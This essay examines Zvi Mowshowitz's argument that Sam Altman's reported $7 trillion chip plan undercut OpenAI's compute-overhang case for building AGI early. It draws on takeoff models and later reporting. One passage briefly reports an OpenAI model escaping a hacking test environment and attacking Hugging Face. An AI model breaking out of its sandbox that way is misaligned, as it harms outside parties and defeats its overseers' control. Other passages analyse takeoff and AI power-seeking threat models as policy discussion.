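# Zvi Mowshowitz on Sam Altman's reported $7 trillion chip plan, February 2024

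## The reported chip plan and OpenAI's argument for building AGI early

On 8 February 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was seeking investors for a project to expand the world's supply of AI chips and the electricity to run them. One unnamed source put the possible cost at $5 trillion to $7 trillion. Most critics asked whether anyone could raise that much or spend it sensibly, but Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, argued that the plan destroyed OpenAI's own safety argument for building advanced AI soon.

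OpenAI's goal is artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Its leaders have written that AGI could do grievous harm, but many of them also thought the world would be safer if it came early. Part of their reasoning was that if AGI came soon, there would be less spare compute for it to use. Compute is the computing power needed to train and run AI models, and it comes mostly from specialised chips. A project to multiply the supply of chips is directly relevant to this argument because it would add compute.

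Mowshowitz discussed the chip plan in one of the long, numbered AI roundups he publishes weekly on his site, Don't Worry About the Vase, so his remarks are quick commentary, and he had only early press reports to work from. Each roundup covers many items under a table of contents. In *AI #48*, from January 2024, he bolded the items he most recommended, and in *AI #41* he advised readers with little time to keep to the sections that interested them. He is also a regular podcast guest, and *Is o3 AGI?* was his ninth appearance on Cognitive Revolution.

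### What the Journal reported

News of the project had begun to leak in January. Fortune (2024) described early talks about a network of fabs, the factories that make computer chips. Altman feared that chips would run short as AI spread. His talks with one company, G42 of Abu Dhabi, had focused on raising $8 billion to $10 billion. The approach was unusual for an AI company. Amazon, Google and Microsoft typically design their own chips and pay outside firms to make them, because a single advanced fab can cost tens of billions of dollars and a network of them would take years to build.

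The Journal's story described a much larger project. According to its opening paragraphs, which OODA Loop (2024) reproduced, people familiar with the matter said that Altman was talking to investors, including the government of the United Arab Emirates (UAE), and that the initiative would cost several trillion dollars. Only one of them gave the range of $5 trillion to $7 trillion, saying that the project could require raising as much as that. The project was meant to remove limits on OpenAI's growth, including the scarcity of expensive AI chips.

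The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman aims to build trillion-dollar AI chip infrastructure* described a proposed partnership between OpenAI, investors, chipmakers and power suppliers. Middle Eastern investors would provide money, and Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), the world's largest contract chipmaker, would build and run the fabs, preferably in the United States. OpenAI would commit to being a major customer, though Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman seeks $5 to $7 trillion* noted that the fabs would also make chips for others. The discussions involved Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan of the UAE and Masayoshi Son, head of the Japanese investment group SoftBank. Altman had reportedly also met the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, whose government was uneasy about foreign control over chip supply.

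OpenAI confirmed the plan's general direction but did not mention its reported cost. A spokeswoman told reporters that the company was having productive discussions about infrastructure and supply chains for chips, energy and data centres. Altman wrote on X that the world needed more fab capacity, energy and data centres than anyone was then planning to build. He called building them critical to economic competitiveness and said that OpenAI would try to help.

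Daniel (2024), in *Sam Altman's $7 trillion AI chip dream has him rounding on critics*, put $7 trillion at 13 times the world's chip sales in 2023. It was also 219 times what TSMC spent on plant and equipment that year, according to Axios' *What Sam Altman's chimerical trillions say about AI hype* (2024), and interest at 4% would come to $280 billion a year. Axios advised readers not to take the number literally, and pointed out that people qualified to build fabs were even harder to find than money. The investor Sam Lessin called the plan "showmanship", as Mollman (2024) reported in *Sam Altman and Elon Musk are 'playing a game of one-upmanship'*. Analysts at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology also doubted that the talks would bring in trillions, but they thought the story worth attention. More compute had so far meant better models, and OpenAI depended on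 Nvidia, which designs the chips, and TSMC, which makes them, and both were already struggling to meet demand.

### What the $7 trillion covered

Within a week, Stephanie Palazzolo reported in The Information's *No, Sam Altman Isn't Raising Trillions of Dollars For Chips* (2024) that Altman had privately told people the $7 trillion was the total that all the participants would need to invest over a period of years. It included real estate and power for data centres as well as chip manufacturing. Palazzolo thought the sum was not necessarily crazy, given that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had just said the world would need $1 trillion of new data centres within four to five years.

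The New York Times published a much fuller history in September 2024, which the Oman Observer reprinted as *Behind OpenAI's audacious plan to make AI flow like electricity* (2024). Its reporters spoke to nine people close to the discussions. Two people briefed on a meeting at TSMC's headquarters said Altman had told the company's executives that his vision of 36 new chip plants and more data centres would cost $7 trillion over many years. The executives found this so absurd that they took to calling him a "podcasting bro". The same article put the cost of a plant at up to $43 billion, so 36 plants would cost about $1.5 trillion at most, under a quarter of the total. Most of the money would therefore go to data centres and whatever else the vision required, which fits Palazzolo's account.

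At an Intel event that February, Altman denied having said that the build-out would require $7 trillion and, according to Fierce Electronics, remarked that one can always find an anonymous source to say something. A month later, according to the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Sam Altman*, he said, "I never said, like, 'We're raising $7 trillion'". OpenAI's spokesperson Liz Bourgeois went further and told the Times that the company had never considered multitrillion-dollar projects. She said it was exploring projects on the scale of hundreds of billions, although everyone's AI infrastructure combined could cost trillions over several decades.

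No published evidence shows Altman asking investors for $7 trillion for OpenAI. He probably did use the figure as an estimate of the whole project's cost to everyone involved, and his narrow denial on the podcast is consistent with that. Bourgeois's denial is harder to reconcile with the account of the TSMC meeting, and the conflict remains unresolved because that account relies on anonymous sources. The safety argument, though, depends on how many chips would be made and how soon, and much less on who would have paid for them, and 36 new plants would have been an enormous addition.

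By September 2024 Altman had cut the plan to hundreds of billions of dollars and was seeking Washington's support with proposals for data centres in the United States. But in August 2025 he said people should expect OpenAI to spend "trillions of dollars" on data centres, as Fortune (2025) reported. By that November the company had committed $1.4 trillion to computing infrastructure, against reported revenue of about $13 billion, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025).

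### Why anyone would speak of trillions

Altman's own explanation, given on the Lex Fridman Podcast, was about demand. Most people own one phone, so a manufacturer that made ten times as many phone chips could not sell them. Demand for compute, he argued, depends on price, as demand for energy does. If compute is cheap, people will have AI read their email all day, but if it is expensive, they may save it for trying to cure cancer. He expected the world to want an amount of compute that is "hard to reason about right now".

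Another way to reach a figure in the trillions is to project the cost of training a single model. Scott Alexander (2024) did this on his blog Astral Codex Ten, starting with OpenAI's past models. GPT-2 cost about $40,000 to train, GPT-3 $4 million and GPT-4 $100 million. One guess for GPT-5, which he called extremely unreliable, was $2.5 billion. On these figures, each generation cost 25 to 100 times as much as the one before. Alexander settled on a factor of 30 and used it to project the cost of later models. He also projected their computing and energy needs, and first compared each model's needs with the world's existing computers.

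| Generation | Training cost | Share of the world's computers, for a six-month run | Energy for training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | $100 million | 1/2,000 | 50 gigawatt-hours |
| GPT-5 | $2.5 billion | 1/70 | 1,500 gigawatt-hours |
| GPT-6 | $75 billion | 1/2 | 45,000 gigawatt-hours |
| GPT-7 | $2 trillion | 15 times all of them | 1.3 million gigawatt-hours |

The computing column starts with GPT-4, whose training plausibly took 10^25 arithmetic operations. All the world's computers together could perform about 10^21 a second, so they would have finished in 10^4 seconds, or under three hours. OpenAI took about six months, which implies that it used roughly one two-thousandth of the total. Because the world's capacity grows about tenfold every five years, Alexander then lowered the later entries, so that GPT-6 might need a tenth of all computers and GPT-7 between a third and all of them.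 A developer planning such a model could not simply buy the chips, because not enough would exist. Electricity poses a similar problem. A six-month training run for GPT-6 would draw about 10 gigawatts, half the output of China's Three Gorges Dam, the largest power plant in the world.

These are 2024 estimates, which Alexander described as very rough. "GPT-6" and "GPT-7" refer to steps in scale, not to any products OpenAI later sold under those names. The result depends heavily on the factor of 30. With a factor of 10 after GPT-5, the cost of GPT-7 falls from $2 trillion to $250 billion. Alexander did not think money was enough, since a model of that size would need far more training text than people have ever written. He expected the series to continue only if each generation either impressed investors enough to pay for the next or helped make it cheaper. Otherwise, he expected the boom to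 end and the bigger models to come decades later.

### The argument for short timelines

In February 2023, a year before the Journal's story, Altman set out OpenAI's strategy in a post on its website, *Planning for AGI and beyond*. The post's reasoning about chips relies on three terms. Timelines are estimates of how long AGI will take to arrive. Takeoff speed is how fast AI then goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. A compute overhang, or hardware overhang, is existing computing power that AI developers have not yet put to use and could use to scale up a new method at once.

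Suppose the largest training run uses 1 unit of compute and a developer could obtain 100. If researchers then discover a method that makes AGI possible, they can use 100 times as much compute within months, and the resulting system's abilities may jump. If the largest run already uses 50 units when they make the discovery, they can only double the compute, and further growth has to wait for new chips.

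Altman combined timelines and takeoff speed into a grid of four cases: AGI may come soon or late, and the takeoff may be slow or fast. In a footnote he wrote that many at OpenAI considered short timelines with a slow takeoff the safest of the four. The reasoning has these steps:

1. A slow takeoff is safer than a fast one, because researchers have more time to learn from real systems how to make them safe, and society has more time to adapt.
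2. A large compute overhang makes a fast takeoff more likely.
3. The overhang will probably be larger if AGI comes late, since chips keep improving and accumulating in the meantime.
4. So AGI that comes soon is more likely to come with a slow takeoff.

The footnote states the first and last steps and names the overhang as the link between them. That link requires the two middle steps, which the footnote doesn't state. Altman added that shorter timelines seemed "more amenable to coordination", without explaining why. Alexander drew the practical conclusion that if developers always build the most capable AI that existing chips allow, AI can at worst advance as fast as the chip supply, which naturally grows slowly.

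The essay *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* defends the same position and states a trade-off that the footnote only implies. Hurrying towards AGI gives up years of preparation now for a longer takeoff later, which helps only if time during the takeoff is more valuable than time before it. Waiting could therefore be better overall even if a slow takeoff is both safer and more likely on short timelines. The essay also lists developments that could suddenly increase the supply of compute, including a jump in the capital available to buy it.

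The argument appeared in a footnote and in hedged language, so it is unclear how much of OpenAI's strategy rested on it. Altman still held to it in March 2024, after the chip plan had become public, when he told the Lex Fridman Podcast that short timelines and a slow takeoff were the safest combination and that he wanted "to make sure we get that slow takeoff". Two members of OpenAI's board, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, had reviewed drafts of the post, according to Obsolete's *Sam Altman's Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI's Safety Strategy*. Both voted in November 2023 to dismiss Altman, who returned within days.

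The body of the post gives other reasons for pressing ahead that do not depend on an overhang. Altman thought it neither possible nor desirable to stop AGI forever. He wanted to release increasingly powerful systems gradually, so that OpenAI could learn from mistakes while the stakes were low instead of having only "one shot to get it right". This would also give governments time to write rules. Wide access would spread power and bring more people into research. He also argued that safety research needs capable models, and that OpenAI's best safety work had come from working with its most capable ones. Still, he wanted the ratio of safety progress to capability progress to increase.

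Scott Alexander replied at the time in Astral Codex Ten's *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, where he compared Altman's post to an imaginary ExxonMobil statement promising to do everything environmentalists ask once climate change starts to be a real threat. Much of the post does concern the future. Altman wrote that OpenAI would change its approach if the dangers of releasing models came to outweigh the benefits, and that AGI developers would probably need to slow down together at critical moments. He added that it might at some point be important for the most advanced developers to agree to limit how fast they increased the compute used for new models.

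## Mowshowitz's charge that the plan contradicted OpenAI's safety case

### From *AI #48* to *AI #51*

Mowshowitz said little about the chip fundraising at first. In *AI #48*, in January 2024, he commented only "Well then" on Altman's effort to raise billions of dollars to build chip factories and secure OpenAI's own supply.

Mowshowitz said more in *AI #50* (2024), published on 8 February, the day of the Journal's story. Responding to Altman's post on X about the world's need for more AI infrastructure, he said "demand" was a better word than "need". He wrote that OpenAI would help because doing so was profitable for the company and for Altman personally, and he asked at what point this would conflict with OpenAI's non-profit mission. OpenAI began as a non-profit laboratory whose articles of incorporation made benefiting humanity a legal duty, and in 2024 a non-profit board still controlled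 its business. Mowshowitz also dismissed Altman's appeal to economic competitiveness, arguing that the United States already dominated AI and was in no danger of falling behind.

He made his main argument later that month in *AI #51*, titled "Altman's Ambition". He wrote that the "entire justification for OpenAI's strategy is invalidated by this move", "even scaling back the misunderstandings" about parts of the story. In his view, the plan showed ambition rather than concern for safety, did not fit OpenAI's non-profit mission, and would "make things riskier faster". He also argued that a company worried about a hardware overhang would not behave this way.

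With its unstated steps filled in, his reasoning about the overhang is as follows:

1. OpenAI defended building AGI soon on the ground that waiting would let a compute overhang grow.
2. The chip project would raise investment in hardware by orders of magnitude.
3. Hardware on that scale would enlarge the overhang.
4. A company that feared an overhang would not work to enlarge it.
5. So OpenAI cannot credibly give the overhang as its reason for haste.

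Mowshowitz put the conclusion more bluntly, writing that OpenAI could go on saying both things, "but we won't believe you". He assumed that more hardware means a larger overhang, which is open to dispute. His separate appeal to the non-profit mission doesn't depend on an overhang. He argued that an organisation with a duty to benefit humanity should not make a dangerous technology riskier, whatever the mechanism. Altman would presumably answer that cheap compute benefits everyone.

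In the same issue, Mowshowitz discussed Altman's written remark that people could "grind to help secure our collective future" or "write substacks" about why we would fail. Mowshowitz publishes on Substack, a newsletter platform, and Fortune covered the remark as part of Altman's response to critics of the plan. Mowshowitz replied that this was "not The Way in any sense", using a favourite phrase of his for the right way to act, and that Altman had to know it. He gave no further reason. The remark assumes that the grinding makes the future more secure, which is what the critics doubted.

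### How much of OpenAI's case depended on the overhang

"Entire justification" is too strong. Most of the reasons in Altman's 2023 post have nothing to do with the supply of chips. The case for releasing models gradually, for example, would be just as good if there were many more fabs.

But these reasons support OpenAI's gradual approach better than its haste. A company could release a series of gradually stronger models over thirty years as well as over five. OpenAI's reasons for wanting AGI soon were in the footnote, which mentioned only the overhang and that short timelines seemed better for coordination. The chip plan may weaken the coordination argument too. Agreement is presumably easier while few companies can afford to build AGI, and a project that sold chips to everyone would let more of them try. Mowshowitz would have had good grounds for the narrower claim that the plan undermined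 OpenAI's stated safety case for hurrying.

He also alluded to a motive that does not depend on chips, building AGI before someone else does. Anyone who believes OpenAI is more careful than its rivals may want it to hurry for that reason alone. One online commenter suggested that Altman thought a bigger lead would give OpenAI more control at pivotal moments, and that chips its competitors could not get would extend that lead. Another pointed out that Altman was not proposing special chips for OpenAI, and that the project sounded more like an attempt to build many more fabs around the world, which would spread capacity out and make specialised chips harder to contain.

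The overhang argument could be sound whatever Altman does. It might gain force if the fabs went ahead, since developers would then have reason to use each batch of chips as it arrived, before a stockpile could form. But the argument assumes that the chip supply grows regardless of what AI developers do. In 2023 OpenAI could say that chips would accumulate anyway and that its only choice was how early to use them. If OpenAI itself speeds up the accumulation, it is partly responsible for the danger and could also choose not to add to it. This is the most defensible reading of Mowshowitz's charge, and it does not require knowing Altman's motives.

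If Altman had changed his mind in the year since the post, he would not have been insincere, since he was entitled to revise a hedged footnote. But in March 2024 he still said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that he wanted short timelines and a slow takeoff. In the same interview he predicted that compute would be "the currency of the future" and perhaps the most precious commodity in the world. Those views would be consistent if he no longer believed that extra chips make a fast takeoff more likely, but he announced no such change.

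OpenAI also never carried out the plan in its reported form, so the talks added no chips, and most of the details came from anonymous sources. Still, even a failed attempt is evidence of what someone wants. Altman had also called for more fabs under his own name, which is itself in tension with the footnote. OpenAI's later commitments to computing infrastructure make it harder to dismiss his words as idle talk.

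### Lovely's and Alexander's versions

Garrison Lovely, a journalist, described the conflict before Mowshowitz did, in his newsletter Obsolete the day after the Journal's story. He found Altman's 2023 footnote "hard to square" with the new report because, he argued, making compute cheaper speeds up AI "without any necessary increase in understanding". The 2023 post had called for safety work to gain on capability work, and a large supply of cheap chips would do nothing to bring that about.

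Lovely claimed less than Mowshowitz did. He predicted that Altman would not raise $7 trillion, but noted that even 1% of it would nearly double the previous year's spending on chipmaking equipment. He set aside the claim about coordination as "far from obvious to me", so he never suggested that the overhang was OpenAI's only reason. He credited the company for publishing its reasoning, and wrote that if Altman had changed his mind about overhangs, it would be great to hear that from him. He speculated that the chip plans had increased tensions with the board members who dismissed Altman in November 2023, though he doubted that any single discovery had prompted the dismissal. Lovely's version is easier to defend because it identifies a contradiction but allows that Altman might be able to explain it.

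Scott Alexander focused more on what the plan revealed about OpenAI's motives. In *Sam Altman wants $7 trillion*, he interpreted the request as a wish to scale up AI quickly and centrally, with one man building the factories and power plants in time for the next big model. If Altman did not get the money, Alexander expected ordinary investment to produce the same chips over decades, with no single company in control. He preferred that outcome because it left more time to prepare. He wrote that people who had trusted OpenAI's good nature because of the overhang argument "are feeling betrayed right now".

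Alexander's impression was that OpenAI was "genuinely interested in safety", but only as far as safety was compatible with scaling up AI as fast as possible. He thought this was far from the worst attitude an AI company could have, though not a reassuring one. On this reading, OpenAI could sincerely offer the overhang argument in 2023, when the argument supported speed, and ignore it in 2024, when it supported restraint. That explains the record better than the theory that Altman never cared about safety, since an indifferent company would have had little reason to publish such a detailed safety argument. It is still damaging to OpenAI, because a safety argument offers no protection if the company follows it only when it favours speed.

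Robert Wright, who was outside the circle of writers on AI risk, raised a similar worry about speed in the NonZero Newsletter a week after the Journal's story. He argued that society could in principle bring each harm from AI under control, including its use by criminals to hack websites, but that a transition without catastrophe would be hard if many different disruptions hit at once.

### The dispute over Altman's sincerity

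One reader of *AI #51* objected to Mowshowitz's statement that Altman "wants" to build chip factories and expand the world's energy supply. "We don't know what Sam Altman wants," the reader replied, adding that we know only what he says he wants and that he is good at persuasion. The reader was surprised that Mowshowitz would make such a slip, since he has written about "simulacra levels", a scheme for sorting statements by whether the speaker means to describe the world or to achieve something else. But the reader also quoted Mowshowitz's remark that Altman lets people see what they want to see and adjusts his answers to the setting.

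This is a fair correction to the wording, but it does little to help OpenAI. If outsiders cannot infer Altman's aims from what he says about chips, they cannot infer them from what he says about safety either, and so have no reason to rely on the 2023 footnote. Mowshowitz had concluded something close to this.

A reader of Lovely's article offered a more substantial defence, arguing that Altman might simply believe faster AI progress is morally good, and that critics were inventing dark motives and mental biases instead. Many of those critics were effective altruists, part of a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. The reader attributed their extreme caution to longtermism, the view that the interests of people in the distant future carry enormous moral weight. Someone who gives more weight to people alive today can reasonably accept more risk, the reader argued, because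 some of them will die waiting for the benefits. The reader cited work by the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the economist Chad Jones that illustrates this trade-off, and added that OpenAI was not going at full speed anyway, since a company that wanted to would disband its safety teams and oppose all regulation.

Others replied that fearing extinction doesn't require a special theory about the distant future. One argued that most people would want great caution about any technology with even a 1% chance of wiping out humanity. Altman's defender answered that people also weigh benefits, and that surveys are a poor guide to what they will accept, since many tell pollsters they distrust genetically modified food and then eat it happily. A few months later, another participant pointed out that OpenAI had since dissolved its alignment team, the group working to make advanced AI act as its developers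 intend.

The defence may well describe Altman's values correctly, but the footnote said that AGI should come soon because that was safer, not because people would die during a delay. If the benefits to people now alive were his real reason, he gave the public a different one. One participant had not seen Altman clearly state the view attributed to him. Another suggested, less flatteringly but also without alleging deceit, that Altman may have used the overhang argument because it seemed to fit, without thinking it through or basing later decisions on it.

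Better evidence emerged in April 2026, when Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz published a long investigation of Altman in The New Yorker, which Mowshowitz reviewed in *OpenAI #16* (2026). They reported that many OpenAI employees had learned of the plan from the Journal's story. "Everyone was, like, 'Wait, what?'" recalled Jan Leike, who then co-led the company's work on controlling AI far more capable than people. Altman insisted at an internal meeting that the safety teams had been "looped in". Leike messaged Altman, urging him not to suggest falsely that the teams had approved the effort.

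Leike's account suggests that OpenAI had not worked out how the chip plan fitted its safety strategy, since the plan surprised the people best placed to do that. It does not prove that Altman had abandoned the overhang argument. Mowshowitz overstated one detail when he said that Altman had announced on Twitter that he intended to raise trillions. In the passage Mowshowitz quoted, the Journal broke the story and Altman joked in response about making it $8 trillion.

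### Mowshowitz's later judgements of OpenAI

*On Lex Fridman's Second Podcast with Altman* (March 2024) notes Altman's remarks on compute and takeoff speed but does not repeat the charge of contradiction. Mowshowitz was mostly happy with the interview and thought many of the answers genuine. He was troubled that Altman called losing control of AI a "theatrical risk" and said that safety researchers had got "hung up" on it. Altman also said that, knowing what he knew now, he would have founded OpenAI as a for-profit company, which suggests that Altman valued its non-profit structure less than Mowshowitz's argument in *AI #51* assumed.

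The same notes contain an inference about Altman's motives that was much weaker than the one about chips. Altman said that during the fight over his dismissal he sometimes thought it would be one of the worst things ever to happen for AI safety. Mowshowitz called this a confession that Altman had been willing to risk safety to keep power. One reader found the argument "kind of horrifying", and another listed innocent explanations: Altman might have thought that a change of chief executive would harm safety more, or might have had such fears only briefly. The chip charge does not have this weakness, because it compares a published argument with a proposed policy and does not depend on guessing what Altman felt.

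Soon afterwards The Information reported that Microsoft and OpenAI were planning a $100 billion data centre under the code name Stargate. Mowshowitz wrote in *AI #58*, in April 2024, that this seemed like the kind of thing they would do. He spent most of the item on the television series of the same name, in which Earth survives through absurd luck while most of its counterparts in other timelines fall. He suggested that the name illustrated how far the real world was from taking reasonable precautions. He did not mention an overhang. He had less reason to, because a data centre puts chips to use, which on OpenAI's 2023 reasoning reduces an overhang, whereas new fabs add to the supply.

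By 2026 the chip plan had become a minor part of a much longer case against Altman. In *OpenAI #16* Mowshowitz said flatly that Altman could not be trusted, and gave more attention to a broken promise about existing chips. In 2023 OpenAI had pledged 20% of the compute it had then secured to Leike's team. Four people who worked on the team or closely with it told The New Yorker that it got between 1% and 2%, and one researcher said that most of this was on the oldest cluster with the worst chips. When Leike complained, the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, told him that the commitment had never been realistic. OpenAI disputes that it kept its better hardware for profitable work. The broken promise is stronger evidence about OpenAI's reliability than the chip plan, because the company explicitly promised a specific share of compute, while criticism of the chip plan relies on a commitment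 inferred from a footnote.

A commenter on the post argued more generally that if none of the constraints Altman sets up ever constrains him, that is evidence about his character. Mowshowitz himself thought Altman's account of his break with Elon Musk was more accurate than Musk's, and accepted that OpenAI still did a good deal of useful alignment work, but he did not think the company had a viable strategy for controlling AI much smarter than people. When OpenAI published proposals for government policy that month, he said he would believe it meant them if it spent serious money and political capital on them.

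In an August interview, Cognitive Revolution's *Pick Your Poison* (2026), Mowshowitz talked more about incompetence than bad faith. An OpenAI model had escaped from a test of its hacking ability and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He was surprised that the supposedly closed test environment had internet access and that nobody had checked on it for a week. He even gave Altman some credit for not signing *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter calling for a temporary slowdown, because Altman's name might have made it less effective.

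In that interview he argued that slowing AI down would require limits on training runs and on the compute available to unreleased models. Delaying public releases would not be enough, because a company could still use its best models internally to build better ones. Altman's 2023 post had raised the possibility of limiting the growth of compute. In September 2026 Altman still said that safety, not business pressure, must determine how fast OpenAI moves, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026).

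## Whether more chips would make the arrival of AGI more abrupt

In his criticism, Mowshowitz assumes that a larger supply of chips would make AI more dangerous, either by bringing AGI sooner or by making AI improve faster once AGI is close. OpenAI had argued for accepting short timelines in order to get a slow takeoff. If new fabs both brought AGI sooner and sped up the takeoff, the world would lose time to prepare and gain nothing in return.

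It is fairly clear that more chips would bring AGI sooner. In the discussion under Lovely's article, even a participant who defended Altman's plan estimated that spending $7 trillion over five years would roughly triple the world's chipmaking capacity, and thought it conceivable that AGI would then arrive in five years instead of ten.

The researcher Tom Davidson modeled takeoff speed in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*. He measured progress in effective compute, which counts better algorithms as well as more chips. His best guess was that training AGI takes 10,000 times as much effective compute as training an AI that can readily do 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value. He defined takeoff as the time it takes to cross that gap, which would be four years if effective compute grew tenfold a year and two years if it grew a hundredfold a year.

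How extra chips affect the length of the crossing depends on when developers start using them. Chips already in use when the crossing begins make it begin earlier but don't necessarily shorten it. Chips that arrive during the crossing, or that developers have in reserve, do shorten it. Fabs take years to build, so a project begun in 2024 could have delivered many of its chips during the crossing, which is the worst time for them to arrive.

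A gradual takeoff can also be fast. Davidson's model implied about three years between AI that can do 20% of human jobs and AI that can do all of them, with significantly superhuman AI within another year. In *Davidson on takeoff speeds*, Alexander compared this to skiing down Mount Everest, a continuous but still terrifying descent.

### Why extra chips might speed up the takeoff

The best-known mechanism is the overhang that OpenAI's argument relied on, and it is stronger for methods that work better at larger scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gave a hypothetical example in which a new design multiplies efficiency by 1.1 in a training run of 10^20 operations but by 4 in one of 10^25. A developer with more chips would therefore gain more from the same discovery.

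Another mechanism needs no spare chips at all. Training a large model takes far more hardware than running it, so the machines that trained an AGI could run many copies of it as soon as training ended. A reader of Alexander's post on the $7 trillion gave an example. Suppose a future model needs 100 million chips to train and 100 to run. Then

100,000,000 ÷ 100 = 1,000,000,

and the developer has a million copies on the day it finishes training, before it buys or rents another chip. The ratio tends to grow with scale. A model ten times as large costs about ten times as much to run, but it also needs more training text, so it may cost a hundred times as much to train. Another reader drew some comfort from the same figures, because an AI that needs so much hardware cannot easily spread to ordinary computers.

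A million copies of an AI would not make research a million times faster, since AI research also needs chips for experiments. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, estimated that AI labour had already roughly doubled the pace of AI research without running into a shortage of compute. He thought this ruled out the strongest claims about compute bottlenecks, but that a shortage could still slow progress later. If it does, the supply of chips will be one of the few limits on the speed of a takeoff, and more fabs would ease that limit. Otherwise, AI could improve itself rapidly on existing chips, and Altman's fabs would make less difference.

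*An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research* suggests that investing earlier does not change the maximum speed of the takeoff if investment would have reached its ceiling by the time the takeoff starts anyway. If investment is still below its ceiling at that point, raising it makes the takeoff significantly faster. In the model, this second case is linked with short timelines, which OpenAI preferred, so a large chip project would do the most harm in the case OpenAI was hoping for.

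### The argument that heavy investment keeps the takeoff gradual

The participant who defended the plan under Lovely's article thought it made a slow takeoff more likely, and cited Paul Christiano, a researcher who expects AI to transform the economy gradually. Christiano had put annual research spending at about $100 billion for hardware and $10 billion for AI, and had guessed that this spending would grow to something like trillions. If AGI arrives gradually, systems that are almost AGI will already be very valuable, and investors will spend heavily on them. One would then expect a multitrillion-dollar build-out before AGI.

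This shows that heavy investment is compatible with a gradual takeoff, but not that more investment causes one. Investment that follows useful AI systems is a sign that progress is gradual, but investment made before those systems exist could still make later progress faster.

The defender also argued that if weaker AI systems already manage people's money, guard their computers and do advanced biology research, the first AGI would find fewer unguarded systems and undiscovered technologies that it could use to gain power. This is a good reason to want capable AI in wide use before AGI arrives, and wide use requires a lot of chips. But those chips could also run copies of the AGI, so the argument works only if the earlier systems are trustworthy and still under human control when the AGI arrives.

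A critic in the discussion replied with two thought experiments to show that bringing AGI forward does not always slow the takeoff and delaying it does not always speed the takeoff up. If a century of technical progress happened overnight, AGI would arrive tomorrow and the takeoff would last a day. If everyone on Earth hibernated for twenty years and then carried on, AGI would come later but the takeoff would be just as fast. The effect depends on which obstacle an action removes. The critic thought that anyone who wants a slow takeoff should leave the main bottleneck in place for as long as possible, and that for most people who expect AGI to come from today's methods, chips are a large part of that bottleneck.

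They also disagreed about *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*, an essay by Hadshar and Lintz that the defender had cited elsewhere. The critic claimed that Hadshar and Lintz explicitly said more chips in the world meant a faster takeoff, which slightly overstates their position. They tied takeoff speed to the overhang, which they thought was plausibly low at the time, and suggested that a leading developer might do well to use up whatever overhang existed. But the critic read them correctly on Altman's plan, since trillions of dollars for fabs would be the kind of sudden jump in capital they warned about.

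The essay is weak evidence for either side, because its authors wrote that neither of them fully accepted the case they were presenting. One reader objected that they treated growth in hardware as fixed. Chipmaking depends on a fragile supply chain across several countries, so a few of those countries could slow it down. The reader thought they might agree to do that more easily than they would agree to limit software.

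An engineer who worked on AI chips made a better case for the plan by distinguishing a stockpile from a steady supply. Suppose investors ignored AI for twenty years while the cost of computing halved every two and a half years. Compute would become 256 times cheaper, so what $7 trillion buys today would cost about $27 billion. Someone who then discovered how to build AGI could scale it up almost immediately. If developers instead used every new chip for AI as soon as it was made, they would see each improvement in turn and could find safety problems before they had the hardware for anything much more powerful.

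The engineer added that AI chips are specialised, so a radically different kind of AI might not run well on them. The critic answered that fabs make whichever chips sell. Even if the new fabs made only AI chips, older fabs would have more capacity for other chips, and larger orders would reduce the cost of chipmaking equipment for everyone.

One participant tried to estimate the size of the effect, assuming that each copy of an AGI needs 20 chips at $25,000 each and that the world spends $900 billion a year on AI chips. That spending adds 1.8 million copies a year. With some set aside for AI research and the rest working around the clock, they are equivalent to 2.9 million workers. For $2.1 trillion a year of chips from Altman's fabs, at $6,000 each, the participant got 572 million workers and admitted that this was "kind of a fast takeoff actually". But those assumptions give only about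 29 million workers. The participant's figure is exactly 20 times too high, apparently because the calculation left out the 20 chips per copy. The corrected result is still ten times the first estimate, but most of the increase comes from assuming cheaper chips.

By the end, the two sides were closer than they had seemed. The participant with the estimate accepted that the plan "makes takeoff faster" but denied that this amounted to a fast takeoff, meaning one too quick for people to respond to. The defender admitted getting carried away and would have preferred to spend half of the $7 trillion on research into controllable AI. The defender also thought that any part of the plan that went ahead would have happened anyway. Nobody gave a convincing reason to think that extra chips would slow the takeoff.

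### When new supply widens the overhang

A hypothetical example shows what is right in the engineer's argument and what is missing. Suppose developers can obtain 100 units of compute, the largest training run uses 50 of them, and new fabs then raise the supply to 400. Suppose also that each unit can run 1,000 copies of the first AGI.

| Situation when the new method appears | Compute available | Largest training run | Immediate room to scale up | Copies all the compute could run |
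|---|---|---|---|---|
| No new fabs | 100 | 50 | 2 times | 100,000 |
| New fabs, and training runs grow with them | 400 | 200 | 2 times | 400,000 |
| New fabs, but training runs stay the same size | 400 | 50 | 8 times | 400,000 |

The fabs widen the overhang only if something keeps training runs from growing in step with the chip supply, such as a technical problem, a regulation or a lack of money for very large runs. But the number of copies that could run quadruples either way, however busy the chips were beforehand.

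The engineer's argument therefore addresses the worry about a stockpile but not the worry about copies. It also assumes that chips in use are unavailable. They can still be part of an overhang, because a company that uses most of its chips to serve customers could move many of them to a promising new method within days if it thought that was worth the lost revenue.

Even if developers used each chip as it arrived, training would keep pace with the hardware only if methods also improved steadily enough, and no chip supplier can promise that.

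### What happened to the chip supply

The 36 plants were not built, and OpenAI turned instead to buying computing capacity. Its $1.4 trillion in commitments presumably encourages chipmakers to expand, but does not show how many extra chips exist because of Altman. Other AI companies were also spending heavily, and a commitment to buy capacity over several years does not mean the data centres are already running.

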